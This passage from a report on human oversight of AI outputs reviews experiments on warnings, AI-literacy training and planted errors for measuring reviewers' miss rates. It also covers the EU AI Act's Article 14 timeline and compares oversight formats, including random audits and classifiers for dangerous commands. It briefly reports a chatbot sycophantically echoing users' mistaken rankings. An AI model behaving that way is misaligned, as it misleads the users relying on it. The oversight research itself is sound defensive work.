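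The warned participants chose 4.4 suitable applicants out of five for the first job, compared with 4.1 in the control group. For the second job, they chose 4.4, compared with 4.5. Neither difference was significant. The control group did so well that there was little room to improve, but the warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. They didn't check significantly more than the control group.

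Short lessons can have the same weakness as warnings. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then decided whether to use ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

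| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in misses could easily be due to chance, while the rise in needless rejections was significant. Overall, students made the right choice about 62% of the time after the introduction and 57% after the longer text. The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful fall in misses, but it gives no sign that students became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

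Longer training with practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop in which they tried out prompts, evaluated the answers and revised the prompts where necessary. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half of them left out important information so that the chatbot would probably answer poorly.

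Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the control group did (74.4% against 79.2%). After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. The workshop also seems to have made them better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

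The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The remaining 116 may therefore have differed in other ways, and nobody tested them again. The workshop taught pupils to notice inadequate answers but didn't cover looking up facts elsewhere.

Training also can't remove every cause of error. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that lessons on AI and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat users' mistaken rankings back to them, but users' errors still spread into its answers in other ways.

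A description of where the AI tends to fail may work better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments on three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after reading such a description. It raises the estimate of p only where that estimate should be higher. To write one, a company has to know where its AI fails, and it may not know this about areas that reviewers rarely check.

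### Planted errors

Airport screening software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught the fake. A company could do the same with AI outputs, for instance by changing one figure in some of the summaries its staff review.

Because the company knows where the planted errors are, it can measure the miss rate directly. If reviewers also miss real errors at that rate, then

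real errors in total = real errors caught / (1 − m).

Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 50 planted errors and catch 20 real ones. The miss rate is 60%, so there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 30 got through. With 50 planted errors, the 95% margin on the miss rate is about 14 percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem, but if ten reviewers split the 50 errors, five each is too few to rank the reviewers.

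Planted errors also make faults seem more common, which may counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. Adding 400 outputs with planted errors to a batch of 10,000 with 40 real errors raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.4% to 4.2%. That may not be enough, since Wolfe and colleagues found the low miss rate in their visual-search experiment when half the images contained a target. To make half the outputs faulty, the company would have to add 9,920 with planted errors, nearly doubling the work. Reviewers who expect more faults would probably also reject more sound outputs.

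Feedback may matter more than frequency. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people much less likely to follow an AI that was always wrong, and more likely to follow one that was always right. But people could have done this just by deciding whether to trust the AI as a whole, whereas real reviewers have to find occasional errors by a system that is usually right.

A reminder may also wear off quickly. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to help participants catch a hidden defect if it came in the very next task, but not if a trouble-free task came in between. Both that study and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands planted errors to measure how often people missed them, but neither tested whether regularly planting errors and giving feedback makes people catch more real ones.

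The method fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. Suppose a batch contains 100 real errors and reviewers catch 30 of them. They catch 90% of the planted errors, because these always involve a round number. The company then measures a miss rate of 10%, estimates that there were 33 real errors, and concludes that about 3 got through, when 70 did. Reviewers may also start looking for round numbers instead of errors, which would raise the real miss rate.

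Irons and colleagues reduced this risk by matching their wrong answers to the right ones, and Beck and colleagues used kinds of mistakes that language models had made. A company could also compare the measured miss rate with the rate from a random expert audit. But planted errors can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, and a misaligned output may contain others. The company also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the output.

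### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as hiring, as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers of systems for these uses to enable human overseers to override the output and stay aware of automation bias.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy already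 applies.

Article 14 is about awareness and sets no limit on the miss rate, so a clear warning or a short lesson could plausibly help a provider meet the part about automation bias. But that might do little to improve decisions. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, warned participants agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they knew it could make errors (4.0 versus 3.0 out of 5), yet they didn't choose significantly better applicants.

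No single format would meet all of the article's requirements, since a warning, for example, doesn't give anyone the power to override a decision. Forcing and source passages would give overseers a better chance to use that power. Planted errors could show whether overseers use it, although the article doesn't specifically require such a test. The technical standards that the EU's standardisation bodies are still preparing may settle what is enough to comply.

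### Which format suits which cause

The table also includes four measures from earlier sections: labelling a polished text as a draft, showing arguments for both answers, auditing at random, and replacing human approval with a classifier.

| Format | Cause of low scrutiny | Effect on missed errors | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Checking takes too much effort | Probably a small fall, with more needless rejections | Whether people open them in ordinary work |
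| AI explanations | Checking takes too much effort | Large rise when the researchers told the AI to justify every answer | The effect of balanced explanations on the same task |
| Uncertainty displays | Reviewers don't know which parts are doubtful | No fall | The same displays with calibrated scores |
| Judging first, or waiting | Deference to the AI's answer | Fell for meals, but bias persisted in psychiatric risk decisions | Which design works, and for how long |
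| Questions about a plan's assumptions | A plan seems plausible | No clear fall compared with no questions | A corrected analysis |
| General warnings | Reviewers underestimate the error rate | Little or no fall | Effects on real errors in long-term use |
| Training with practice | Reviewers don't know how AI fails | Pupils judged answers better | A randomised test with a later follow-up |
| Planted errors with feedback | Errors are rare, and reviewers don't learn what they missed | Unknown for AI outputs | Whether people catch more real errors |
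| "Early Draft" label | The text looks finished | Unknown, though people became more willing to criticize | How many flaws people caught |
| Arguments for both answers | Reviewers consider only the AI's answer | Fell in an unplanned analysis | A planned test with a strong model |
| Random audits | Nobody checks the confident cases | Finds some errors and can reveal a pattern | How often auditors miss rare errors |
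| Classifier instead of approval | Too many prompts | Large fall for dangerous commands | False alarms in the same test |
| None of these | The reviewer wants the answer to be true | Unknown | A test that randomly assigns which answer people want |
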